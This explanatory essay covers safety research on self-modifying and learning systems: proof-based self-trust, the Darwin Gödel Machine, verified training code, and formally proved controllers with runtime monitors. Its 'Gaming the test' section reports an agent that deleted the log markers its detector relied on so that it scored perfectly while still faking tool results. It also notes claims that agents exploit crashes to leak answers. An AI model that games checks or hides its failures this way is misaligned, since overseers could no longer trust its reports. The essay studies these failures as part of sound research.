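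Another limit comes from the definition of trust. The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to change itself, which is reassuring only if the agent was safe to begin with. An agent with harmful goals could satisfy every assumption and would keep those goals just as reliably. The agent has to find only that its successor needs no changes, whereas in the 2013 problem it had to prove that its successor was safe. Demski and colleagues also want to apply the definition to people, and ask when people would have no reason to wish that an AI system were different. That question bears on whether the system was safe to start with, but the theorems don't yet cover it.

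A follow-up note, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, relaxes the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most ε, the error carries through the proof without growing, and no self-modification looks more than ε better than making no change. An agent that learns might reduce ε over time. For tiling, the error would have to shrink to zero for all available self-modifications together, because each could change a different future choice.

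## Implementing proof-based self-modification, and the case for testing instead

Ramana Kumar and Benja Fallenstein tried to implement model polymorphism, one of the repairs to the Löbian obstacle, in working software. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein worried that people who worked only on the theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties were.

### A proof assistant that reasons about itself

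They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), a standard logic for checking mathematics and programs. They wanted HOL4 to prove theorems of the form "if HOL proves P, then P". Because of Löb's theorem, HOL can't prove this for every P from its own axioms, so they had to add an assumption.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes a construction that uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which the user of HOL4 works. Inner HOL is a description of the same logic inside outer HOL, where formulas are data and the rules of proof are operations on that data. For example, "the valve is shut" is a claim about a valve in outer HOL, but in inner HOL it is a tree of symbols, and one can ask whether a proof of that tree exists. The tool has to derive the claim about the valve from the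 statement that such a proof exists.

It does so in two steps. The first uses a soundness theorem that Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved: whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model assigns sets to the symbols that make the axioms true. The second step, which was new, builds a model in which every symbol means the same as its counterpart in outer HOL. So if inner HOL proves P, then P is true in this model and therefore also in outer HOL.

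The user supplies a formula and a list of the definitions it depends on. The tool works up from the formula's smallest parts, proving a "certificate theorem" for each, which states that the meaning of the inner version matches the outer version. For "the number after x", it proves one theorem for x and one for "the number after", then combines them. It also replays each of the user's definitions inside the model. The result is the theorem "if inner HOL proves P, then P", where P is the user's formula. The tool can produce this theorem even for a false P, which is harmless because a false P has no proof. The program is about 1,800 lines long, with another 1,000 lines of supporting proofs, and HOL4 checks every step.

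MIRI reported that the most important unexpected difficulty came from definitions that cover many types at once. (HOL's users call this polymorphism, but it is unrelated to the "model polymorphism" of the previous section.) A single definition of "list" covers lists of numbers, lists of lists and so on indefinitely, and the model has to give each its own meaning. The tool handles only the finitely many cases that occur in the user's formula, and labels each with its type to keep them distinct.

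The added assumption is that outer HOL has a type large enough to contain the model, which has to hold a copy of nearly everything in outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a type whose size is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached by joining together fewer than that many smaller sets or by taking all the subsets of a smaller set. A model of HOL doesn't strictly require a type this large. They chose this size because set theorists have studied it for a long time, which gives some confidence that the assumption is consistent.

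### Replacing a system more than once

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. One safe rule is to accept an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next update, and a comparison of the code shows that the replacement mechanism is unchanged. A single reflection theorem is enough to justify this rule. If updates can also change the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, the system must require a proof that the new version is safe with whatever mechanism it contains. The new version may then need its own reflection theorem.

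The basic theorem can't be reused in this way. The outer proof assumes an inaccessible cardinal and the inner proof may not, so each further generation has to make do with one cardinal fewer. This is the chain of weaker theories again, and model polymorphism is the way out. Let Large(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals nested one inside another, and let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The first version, v₀, installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL of this statement:

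for every t, if Large(t), then Safe(t, v)

From the existence of such a proof, the tool's theorem lets one conclude:

for every t, if Large(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)

Trusting the proof uses up one cardinal. But installing v uses up one of v₀'s updates, so v has to be safe for only t updates for v₀ to be safe for t + 1, and the two losses cancel. If someone has checked Safe(0, v₀), meaning that v₀ is safe apart from its replacement mechanism, then for every t, Large(t) implies Safe(t, v₀). This is the form of statement v₀ requires for a successor, so v₀ could install a copy of itself, and so could the copy. Removing the condition Large(t) requires assuming that it holds for every t. This follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger axiom about infinite sets that logicians also use elsewhere.

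The program Milawa could already replace its own proof checker if given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also prove. This avoids the need for a reflection theorem, but a successor can only prove statements faster than its ancestor, not prove any new ones. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would instead require a proof that every statement the new checker accepts is true.

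### What the grant paid for

The acknowledgments in the 2015 paper name a colleague and the reviewers but no funder. In December 2015, MIRI wrote that the FLI grant would let the pair continue their work, with toy agents as their next goal. The build instructions for the code, *hol-reflection*, credit the grant. It therefore seems that the theorem came before the grant, and that the grant paid for further work on the code and the attempt to build an agent. Revathi Kumar's profile of the project lists a workshop on self-reference in type theory and automated theorem provers, which MIRI hosted on April 1–3, 2016.

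Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported on their progress at FLI's Asilomar conference in January 2017, in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. They wrote on one of their first slides, "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear". They made an exception for reasoning about more powerful agents, where logic already supplies a precise problem to work on.

Their test environment was Botworld, a grid world in which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The task was to build a robot that can turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design, where "safe" might mean that a certain other robot survives. The first robot's program follows the suggester-verifier design from the 2014 paper. By January 2017 they had a formal definition of Botworld, the design of the agent and part of the proof that it works. The library for model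 polymorphism and Candle, the verified theorem prover they relied on, were both unfinished, and no robot had yet approved a successor.

Two difficulties slowed them down. The agent should be able to run any suggester program it is given, but CakeML, the programming language they used, had no verified way to run code that arrives as data, so they pasted the suggester's code into the agent's. The other difficulty was scale, because a suggester's proof has to include a copy of Botworld, the definition of the robot's goal and all the machinery of model polymorphism, and the 2015 tool's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They had begun a second version that takes definitions as axioms wherever possible.

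Kumar estimated that finishing the agent would take four person-years, on top of the more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. Open Philanthropy thought $60,000 a year was too little for one graduate student, but even at that rate, four years would cost $240,000, about six and a half times Kumar's grant. The project was meant to find out whether the details work out and how hard they are, and it gave a better answer about the difficulty.

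The 2017 slides announced a draft report and another talk, at a conference on AI and theorem proving in Obergurgl, Austria. By then Kumar was working at Data61, an Australian research organisation. The formal description of HOL is the part of this work with the clearest later use. Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, in *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, built on it to prove that a richer version of the logic is consistent. But Kumar and his co-authors had made that description before the FLI grant, and two of them had support from British and Swedish funders, so it would be wrong to credit FLI with it.

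### Steunebrink's objections to proof

Bas Steunebrink spoke at the same conference and wanted to drop the proofs. He had worked on the proof-based approach himself, co-writing a 2011 paper with Jürgen Schmidhuber on ways to implement the Gödel machine. That machine, which Schmidhuber described in 2003, makes no rewrite without a proof.

Steunebrink's first objection in his grant abstract was to idealised assumptions. He told Davey (2016), in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?*, that nobody can describe the environment in full or foresee where the agent will end up. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) adds in a footnote that the goal itself might be flawed, in which case the system would perfect itself in pursuit of the wrong thing. This objection is strong against any proof that a system will do good in the world, but weaker against a narrow claim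 about code, such as that an operating system never overwrites a file.

The second objection, that trust in successors gradually declines, is correct for the chain of weaker theories. It doesn't apply to the design in Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which keeps trust constant from one generation to the next but requires a stronger axiom. They had no working agent to demonstrate this.

His third objection, about the resources the search requires, seems the most damaging. Steunebrink and his co-authors complain that researchers usually start with an agent and a candidate change and ask whether the agent can prove the change safe and beneficial, leaving out how the agent comes up with the candidate. Botworld's design has the same gap. Its verifier only has to check a proof, which is easy. The suggester has to find a useful change that also has a proof, and the design places no requirements on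 how it does so.

### Experience-based AI

Steunebrink's alternative, described in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), restricts the kind of change a system can make. Every self-modification must be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system grows its knowledge from a small "seed" of designer-written code and stores it in small pieces called granules. Suppose a robot forms the granule "pressing the handle opens the door". It adds this to what it already knows and begins to use it cautiously. If the prediction keeps coming true, the granule's rating rises and the robot relies on it more. If doors stay shut, the robot drops it. The robot never reasons in advance about whether the change is good. Instead, the record of how well the change worked serves as what Steunebrink calls a backward-looking "proof". He gave an existing program, AERA, as an example.

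Safety then depends on education. Teachers put the system through cycles of lessons and tests, including pressure tests that make it struggle to keep to its constraints. If it fails, they teach it again or redesign it. Steunebrink added that the system's values have to become stable before it is powerful enough to stop people from switching it off.

Steunebrink openly disagreed with the people who wanted proofs. A survey of draft principles for the Asilomar conference included one requiring systems that modify algorithms, including their own, to do so in a way that "retains verifiable safety of the full new system". On a slide, he called this approach "wrong and unsafe". A revised wording replaced the verification requirement with one for strict safety and control measures, but he thought this still missed the point, which was getting the AI to understand how its actions lead to violations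 of ethical constraints.

In another talk, Steunebrink argued that experience-based systems will improve themselves recursively, assuming that the world has regularities to exploit and is "not too deceptive and adversarial". That assumption is also an idealisation, and his conclusion concerns improvement, not safety. Reversing a change doesn't undo any harm the system did while trying it out. The 2016 paper also concedes that although the system can't delete its built-in drives, careful programming can't stop it from getting around them by other means, such as operating on its own hardware. The researchers relied on tests to reveal whether the system had come to value its constraints, but the theory of how to design such tests was still being developed.

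The FLI grant supported the 2016 paper, according to its acknowledgements. Steunebrink later moved on to another architecture, which *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) presents as general intelligence in the sense of "work on command".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models that can write code revived the testing approach. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with benchmark scores. They argued that even a tool that seems certain to help a coding agent, such as one for running tests, can suit one model and confuse another, and nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

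The agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which gives the model its tools and organises its work. The model stays fixed and the agent rewrites only the code. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours high scores and agents with few offspring, but any agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A model reads the logs of the parent's test results and proposes one new feature.
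3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, and it goes on to further tasks.

So the system can accept a change that isn't an improvement. A variant that scores worse than its parent stays in the archive and can have descendants. This turned out to be useful, since the line leading to the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, included two drops in score. The system tested promising agents on 60 tasks and the top ones on 200.

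After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The second gain is about a third smaller because picking the best of many agents favours lucky ones, and with only 50 tasks, chance alone shifts a score by about seven points in either direction.

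The rest looks real. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used during the search, while the starting agent scored 14.2 percent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench and the original code scored 19 percent. When the researchers had the starting agent make all the modifications, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the evolving agents did get better at modifying agents, at least in this narrow sense. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

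Several projects have since extended the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent together with all its descendants, because an agent that programs well doesn't necessarily produce descendants that do. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience. In the 2025 system, agents couldn't change the procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive. Hyperagents, another successor mentioned in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves.

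The gains in this later work are less consistent than they look from the headline numbers. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post that collects such results, reports that a system built on the model Kimi K3 raised its score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks with one set of edits to its own software around the model. The post points out that the higher score doesn't show that the system got better at finding its next improvement. It also describes a benchmark in which a separate program tests each edit on hidden tasks. Over 111 runs, the results varied sharply between models and between tasks.

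### Gaming the test

Zhang and colleagues also gave their system a different goal, to stop its language model from inventing tool use, and one agent cheated. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its results without using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect these inventions, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call.

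Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as removing invented tool results from the text. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed the markers from the log, so the detector found nothing while the model kept inventing results. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they say the agents cheated more often when it wasn't hidden. The paper describes this case in an appendix, and its main text reports no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

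*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a second-hand account of a similar case in a later benchmark, the Meta-Agent Challenge. In its account, an agent built a program that was meant to crash, because the error messages would contain the answers. It also claims that stronger models cheat more often and less visibly.

A proof requirement would not have stopped the agent that removed the markers. If the goal is the score, removing the markers increases expected utility, and a Gödel machine with that goal could in principle have proved this and made the same change. The failure was in the specification, which is the reason Kumar and Fallenstein gave for calling proofs premature.

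### What testing can replace

Testing completely replaces proof for questions such as whether a new editing tool helps a particular model, because nobody can write down the theorem to prove. Most changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine raise questions of this sort. Testing also avoids Steunebrink's third objection, since the system can try a change without first finding an argument for it.

Testing is much weaker against rare and serious failures. If n independent tests reveal no failure, one can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. If each of the 200 tasks would have exposed any dangerous behaviour and none did, that would rule out failure rates above about 1.5 percent at that confidence level. Reaching the one-in-a-million level in the previous section's example would take about three million tests without a failure for every rewrite. Even then, the result holds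 only for conditions like those in the tests, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently at other times. Testing also means running the successor before anyone knows whether it is safe, so safety during testing depends heavily on the sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which the successor runs.

The sandbox is ordinary software with a definite job, which makes it a reasonable thing to prove correct. Kumar and Fallenstein recommended this kind of division in 2017. They modeled it on seL4, an operating system kernel whose design reduces a broad question about security to whether the code does what it should. The same idea would have helped with the cheating agent, whose markers were in a file it could edit. "No self-modification may change the logging code" is a precise requirement, and comparing the files before and after each rewrite would be enough to enforce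 it. This is the same kind of check as the simple rule for the operating system, which leaves the replacement mechanism unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. But an agent that may rewrite that part too can't rely on comparing files. It would need a way to judge whether the new version deserves the same trust, which is the problem Fallenstein and Kumar built their tool to study.

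## Proving the software and physical system around a model correct

As with a sandbox, someone can specify exactly what the code that trains a model should do. The same is true of a train's braking system, even if a neural network makes some of the decisions. Alex Aiken's FLI grant was for proofs about learning software, and André Platzer's was for proofs about moving machines.

### From graphical models to Certigrad

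Aiken planned to write inference algorithms for probabilistic graphical models together with proofs that they are correct. Suppose that 1 percent of pumps have a fault, and that an alarm sounds for 90 percent of faulty pumps and 5 percent of good ones. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a fault is about 15 percent (0.009 out of 0.0585). An exact algorithm has to return the right number for this model and any other a user might write, including models with hundreds of connected quantities, where nobody can check the answer by hand.

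The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) page on Aiken lists no publications or software. The work that best fits his plan is Certigrad, a machine learning system that Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) present in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. Aiken is not an author, and Certigrad is not a version of any of his four algorithms. But its developers kept formal proofs together with the code, as he had proposed. They acknowledge an FLI grant. Dill also co-wrote Reluplex, one of the neural network verifiers of 2017.

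Certigrad trains models by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient measures how the loss changes when each weight changes, and the standard way to compute it is backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss. A wrong gradient is the kind of bug Aiken had warned about, because people can easily blame the bad results on noisy data or a poor choice of model. Selsam and colleagues mention a case from Theano, a machine learning library that was then almost ten years old. Someone reported a model whose loss kept diverging in the middle of training. The Theano team agreed that it was probably a bug only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems, and they had still not found the cause when the paper was written.

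### How a failed proof finds a bug

Selsam and his co-authors used Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, so the program, its specification and the proof are all in one language. They explain the method with the softplus function, a smooth relative of the ReLU:

softplus(x) = log(1 + exp(x))

A programmer needs its gradient and writes 1/(1 + exp(x)). The specification is that, for every x, the program returns the gradient of softplus at x. The programmer tells Lean to expand the definitions and apply the known rules for logarithms, exponentials and sums. Lean then displays what remains to be proved:

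1/(1 + exp(x)) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x))

This is false except at x = 0, so the proof can't continue. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written, and the same proof steps succeed once the program uses it. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both formulas give one half there. At x = 2, the wrong formula gives 0.12 instead of 0.88.

Once a Lean proof is complete, a small separate program can check it. People can then rely on the proof without understanding it, but someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it is the right one.

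### What Certigrad's theorem covers

Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs, which are networks of calculation steps where some of the steps draw random numbers. The loss is an average over all possible draws, so backpropagation can only estimate its gradient from the draws it happens to get. Here is the specification:

expected value of bprop(g, θ, X) = gradient with respect to θ of the expected value of cost(g, X)

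In this equation, g is the graph, θ is a parameter, X is the list of values at the nodes in one random run, and cost adds up the values at the final nodes. A single estimate may be too high or too low, but the estimates must be right on average.

For example, suppose a graph draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The expected cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. The program can draw z as θ + ε, where ε is random with mean 0, and return 2(θ + ε). With θ = 3 and ε = 0.5, it returns 7 instead of 6, but the average over many draws is 6. A bug that returned z instead of 2z would give an average of 3. Training would still move in the right direction, but more slowly, and the noise would make the bug hard to see.

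Certigrad's developers started with a version of bprop that always returned zero and used the unfinished proof to work out what the code should be. When a branch of the proof required a value with a certain average, they worked out which value that was and put it in the code. This gave them a simple program that handled one parameter at a time and repeated a lot of work. They then wrote a faster version, which stores intermediate results, and proved it equivalent to the first. Although the new code was short, they found two mistakes in it while trying to prove the equivalence, one conceptual and one of syntax.

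The specification had errors too. The equation above does not hold for every graph, and the proof failed until the developers added the missing conditions. Each node needs its own identifier, each final node must hold a single number, and certain steps must be differentiable for all values of the random draws. The integrals involved must also exist and behave well when one takes gradients through them. The theorem does not cover graphs that break these conditions, so the developers wrote another program that tries to prove that a given model meets them. It succeeded for the model they wanted to train.

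### Speed, and what the proof leaves out

That model was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few random quantities and rebuild the images from them. Selsam and his co-authors trained it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using both Certigrad and TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Both ran on two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7 percent longer for each pass through the data.

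The proofs add no running time, because Lean checks them once during development. Most of the training time goes into multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does by calling Eigen, an optimised C++ library that nobody had verified for the purpose. The theorem applies to the running program only if Eigen's operations match the ones in the proof. The 7 percent figure is good evidence that verified code can manage a training run with little slowdown, but it doesn't show how fast a system would be if its matrix code were also verified.

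The theorem is also about real numbers with unlimited precision, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and a largest value. The correct formula for the softplus gradient, exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)), is nearly 1 at x = 100. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, exp(100) is too large to store, so the computer divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". Selsam and his co-authors regard such errors as well understood and separate from the mathematical mistakes they were targeting. That is fair, but either kind of error can make a training run fail.

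Finally, they assumed the standard facts about real numbers, integrals and gradients instead of proving them from first principles. This saves much work, but one false assumption can invalidate the whole proof. Their example is the harmless-looking rule that x/x = 1, without the exception for x = 0. It gives 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 one can prove that any program is correct. Their first draft deliberately used unsound assumptions, leaving out conditions on integrals for simplicity. To fix this, they added conditions to the theorem but didn't have to change the code.

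### Verified learning code in 2026

Shahin (2026) avoids the assumed rules, at least for simple functions. The program in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* takes derivatives using only theorems from Mathlib, a large library in which volunteers have proved the rules of calculus from basic definitions. Given log(3/x), it returns the derivative −1/x, the condition x ≠ 0, and a proof that the derivative is right wherever the condition holds. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. However, it works only for functions of one variable, and a neural network's loss depends on all its weights.

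A much larger project, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), covers the networks themselves. It is a system in Lean with an interface much like that of PyTorch, the most common library for neural networks. George and colleagues proved that backpropagation computes the exact derivative of any well-formed graph, provided that the derivative of each operation is correct. The ReLU has no derivative at 0, so graphs that contain it need an extra condition. The theorem is again about real numbers, but they also defined 32-bit arithmetic in Lean bit by bit, including rounding, infinities and "not a number". They proved that its basic operations give the exact result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows.

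Code for graphics processors now takes Eigen's place, and it remains unverified. TorchLean explicitly assumes that this code agrees with its definitions, an assumption that can be tested. Running everything in the bit-level arithmetic instead is extremely slow. One experiment refined a neural controller by searching for inputs where it failed. The search took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. That is too slow for training a large model, so for now developers must choose between speed and a proof that covers the arithmetic.

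Other work in Lean concerns what a learning algorithm achieves, beyond whether its code computes the right gradient. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* gives a formal proof that decision stumps, which classify by comparing one number with a threshold, satisfy the "probably approximately correct" guarantee from the 2015 agenda. While writing this 2020 proof, the researchers found errors and many missing details in several published explanations of the result, even though it is a first-year topic in learning theory.

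### Correct code, dangerous model

None of these theorems about gradients would make a trained model safe. Take a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. An engineer wants a model to predict this distance and collects three measurements: 0 metres at speed 0, 2.5 metres at speed 5, and 10 metres at speed 10. The model is a straight line, and the training code, with a proof that its gradients are exact, finds the line with the smallest squared error:

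predicted distance = v − 0.83

The model's prediction is never off by more than 1.7 metres on the training data. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, it predicts a stopping distance of 29 metres, but the car needs 90. A driver who relied on the prediction would begin to brake about 60 metres too late. The code did what its specification required, and more proofs about the code would not fix the error, because it comes from the choice of data and of a straight line. Ruling out the crash requires proving a statement about the car.

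### A proof that a train can stop

Platzer's tools are for statements of that sort. He developed differential dynamic logic, in which one describes a machine as a program that mixes decisions with differential equations for its motion. A train makes a good example, and Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use one in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. The train is at position x with speed v and must not pass the point e. Its controller either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A, and it may have to wait up to T seconds before it can choose again. The safety claim is:

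Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] x ≤ e

Init describes the starting conditions, Ctrl the controller's choice and Plant the motion that follows. The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the train starts under the conditions in Init, it will never be past e, however long it drives.

The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if

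x + (vT + AT²/2) + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first bracket is the distance the train covers while it accelerates for T seconds, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the speed is 20 metres per second, B is 1, A is 0.5 and T is 1 second. The train could stop in 200 metres if it braked at once. If it accelerates first, it covers 20.25 metres and then needs 210.1 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if at least 230.4 metres remain.

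The proof uses an invariant, a condition that stays true through every cycle. Here the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means the train can still stop in time.

- It holds at the start, because Init requires it.
- It implies safety, because v²/(2B) is never negative, so x ≤ e.
- Braking preserves it. The position x grows at rate v while v²/(2B) shrinks at rate v, so their sum stays the same.
- Accelerating makes the sum grow, but the controller's rule keeps it at or below e even after the full T seconds.

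Each cycle therefore leaves the train able to stop, and by induction it can still stop after any number of cycles. KeYmaera X, the successor to the tool in Platzer's grant proposal, checks proofs like this one. The result covers all positive values of A, B and T and every controller that obeys the rule, including controllers not yet built. But the theorem is about equations, so if ice on the rails reduces the real braking rate below B, the train can pass e without contradicting the proof.

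### ACAS X and the results of the grant

The best-known use of this approach is the analysis of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that advises pilots. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out the relative positions of two aircraft in which a given piece of advice is safe, under a precise set of assumptions, and proved that their answer is right. They also extended the proof to cases in which the system changes its advice later. This gave them something to compare the actual system with. In a shorter paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they discuss cases where the advice from the version of ACAS X they examined conflicted with their theorem. (A later variant, ACAS Xu, supplied the neural networks on which researchers tested the first verifiers.)

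The theorem's practical value depends on its assumptions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) criticised the existing analyses, one of which Platzer had co-written, for severely restricting how the other aircraft may manoeuvre, which limits the guarantees in real encounters.

Platzer's FLI project was meant to make such proofs easier. Revathi Kumar (2016) lists the first year's results in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*. The grant supported major contributions to KeYmaera X, including its first public release as open-source software. Platzer's group added proof methods that replace one part of a large formula with an equivalent part without taking the rest apart, and tried them on pieces of the existing ACAS X proof. The only publication listed, by Nathan Fulton and Platzer, is about writing proofs as objects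 that other programs can check independently. There were also tutorials, a talk and an undergraduate course. Students in the course used KeYmaera X, and Platzer's group improved the tool after watching where they had trouble.

All of this work is useful for verifying machines in general, but very little of it concerns AI. The group left models of AI-based systems for the second year, along with ways to turn verified models into code that runs on real machines. This fits Open Philanthropy's worry about researchers continuing work they would have done anyway, although Platzer had requested funding for better tools.

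### Letting an unproved controller act within proved limits

A proof like the one for the train doesn't specify how the controller chooses between braking and accelerating when both are allowed. One can therefore train a neural network to make that choice so as to save energy or keep to the timetable, and check each choice against the rule just before the train acts on it. Platzer and Stefan Mitsch had developed a method called ModelPlex, which derives such a check from the proved model, along with a proof that the check is correct. For the train, the check passes if the network selects braking, or if it selects accelerating and the inequality above holds.

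Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, applied this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Errors are a serious matter when the agent is driving a car, so they wanted safety during learning as well as afterwards. They use two monitors. The controller monitor tests whether an action is one that the proof allows, and the model monitor tests whether the machine has moved as the equations predict. Each step of learning goes like this:

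1. The model monitor compares the last movement with the equations.
2. If they agree, the agent chooses among the actions that pass the controller monitor.
3. If they disagree, the agent may choose any action at all.
4. The agent acts, observes the result and learns from it.

Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe for as long as the model monitor finds no disagreement, whichever learning algorithm it uses. Step 3 allows actions that the equations don't mark as safe because, once the equations have turned out to be wrong, the marked actions may be no better than the others. The agent then gets a reward for steering back towards situations that the model describes correctly. In experiments that Fulton and Platzer call preliminary, this reduced the number of unsafe states in a simulated cruise control. The model monitor can only check movements that have already happened, so it can't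 prevent harm from the first movement that the model gets wrong.

Researchers elsewhere arrived at much the same idea using a different logic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a "shield" either gives the agent a list of safe actions or corrects its choice only when that choice is unsafe. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent can observe the whole state, including its exact position and speed. Many learned controllers instead act directly on sensor data. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the controller monitor to them but omits the model monitor. Safety then depends on reading the position and speed correctly from the sensor data, usually with a trained model.

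Fixed limits have to allow for the worst case, which can make a machine needlessly slow. If the train is known only to brake at 0.5 metres per second squared or better, it must allow 400 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements along the way establish a rate of at least 0.8, 250 metres are enough. Feng and colleagues loosen the limits in this way as the train gathers data. They require a proof that better knowledge never turns a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, the final guarantee holds only with high probability.

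### A neural driver that crashed 996 times

The most informative test so far used a simulated motorway. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved a rule for following another car in a single lane, similar to the rule for the train, and trained a neural network to drive. The network did well in the simulator, but when they made the car in front brake hard, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. Every run began in a state where the rule guarantees that a crash is avoidable. Cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, so the network had hardly ever encountered this during training. This is the same problem as in the stopping-distance example, now in a real learning system, and exact gradients would not have helped.

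The same network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions with a fallback, and none with a shield that picked the safe action the network ranked highest. Both versions also earned about three times the reward of the unprotected network. But the theorem doesn't quite cover these runs. The simulator departed from the equations so often that the original model monitor would have switched the shield off most of the time, and Prebet and colleagues had to relax that monitor.

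They found several such mismatches. In the simulator's default settings, the "brake" action only lowers the car's target speed. If a car is travelling at 10 with a target of 20, braking lowers the target to 15 and the car still speeds up. They changed that setting before training their own network. In some other runs, the car crashed even though it braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator computed motion in steps that were too coarse, and they disappeared with finer steps.

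Engineers can also use the proved rule to check the network before it drives. Prebet and his co-authors trained a second, smaller network with much more hard braking in its training, and it drove 1,000 test runs without a crash. By the 3/n rule, that suggests a failure rate below about 0.3 percent in conditions like those of the test. They then searched the whole range of permitted inputs for places where the network breaks the rule, and in 1.9 hours found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour. When they started the simulator from inputs in those regions and made the car in front brake hard, they recorded 8,713 crashes. This search has to analyse the network's trained weights, which the monitor does not use.

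## Guarantees about a trained model's errors

Prebet and colleagues could search their driving network for mistakes because they had a proved rule for safe driving to compare it with. Nobody has a rule like that for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, which is why people train models to do it. A guarantee about such a model has to cover something else, such as how often it makes mistakes or how easily someone can cause them.

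Percy Liang's FLI project looked for guarantees that still hold when conditions change. He told Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that average accuracy is a poor basis for safety, asking "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" He would rather a system say "I don't know" than give a wrong number when someone asks how many painkillers to take. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists two papers from the project's first year. One describes a system that turns questions into formal queries and, if certain modelling assumptions hold, either gets the query right or declines to answer. The other estimates a model's error rate on unfamiliar data. Liang and his students later worked on limiting the harm from corrupted training data and from small changes to a model's input.

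### Estimating errors without labels

Measuring an error rate normally requires labels, the right answers for a set of examples. After conditions change, there may be plenty of new data but no labels. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed how to estimate the error without labels if each input splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent of one another for any given true label. If the label is an animal's species, its photograph, call and footprint might come close to meeting this condition.

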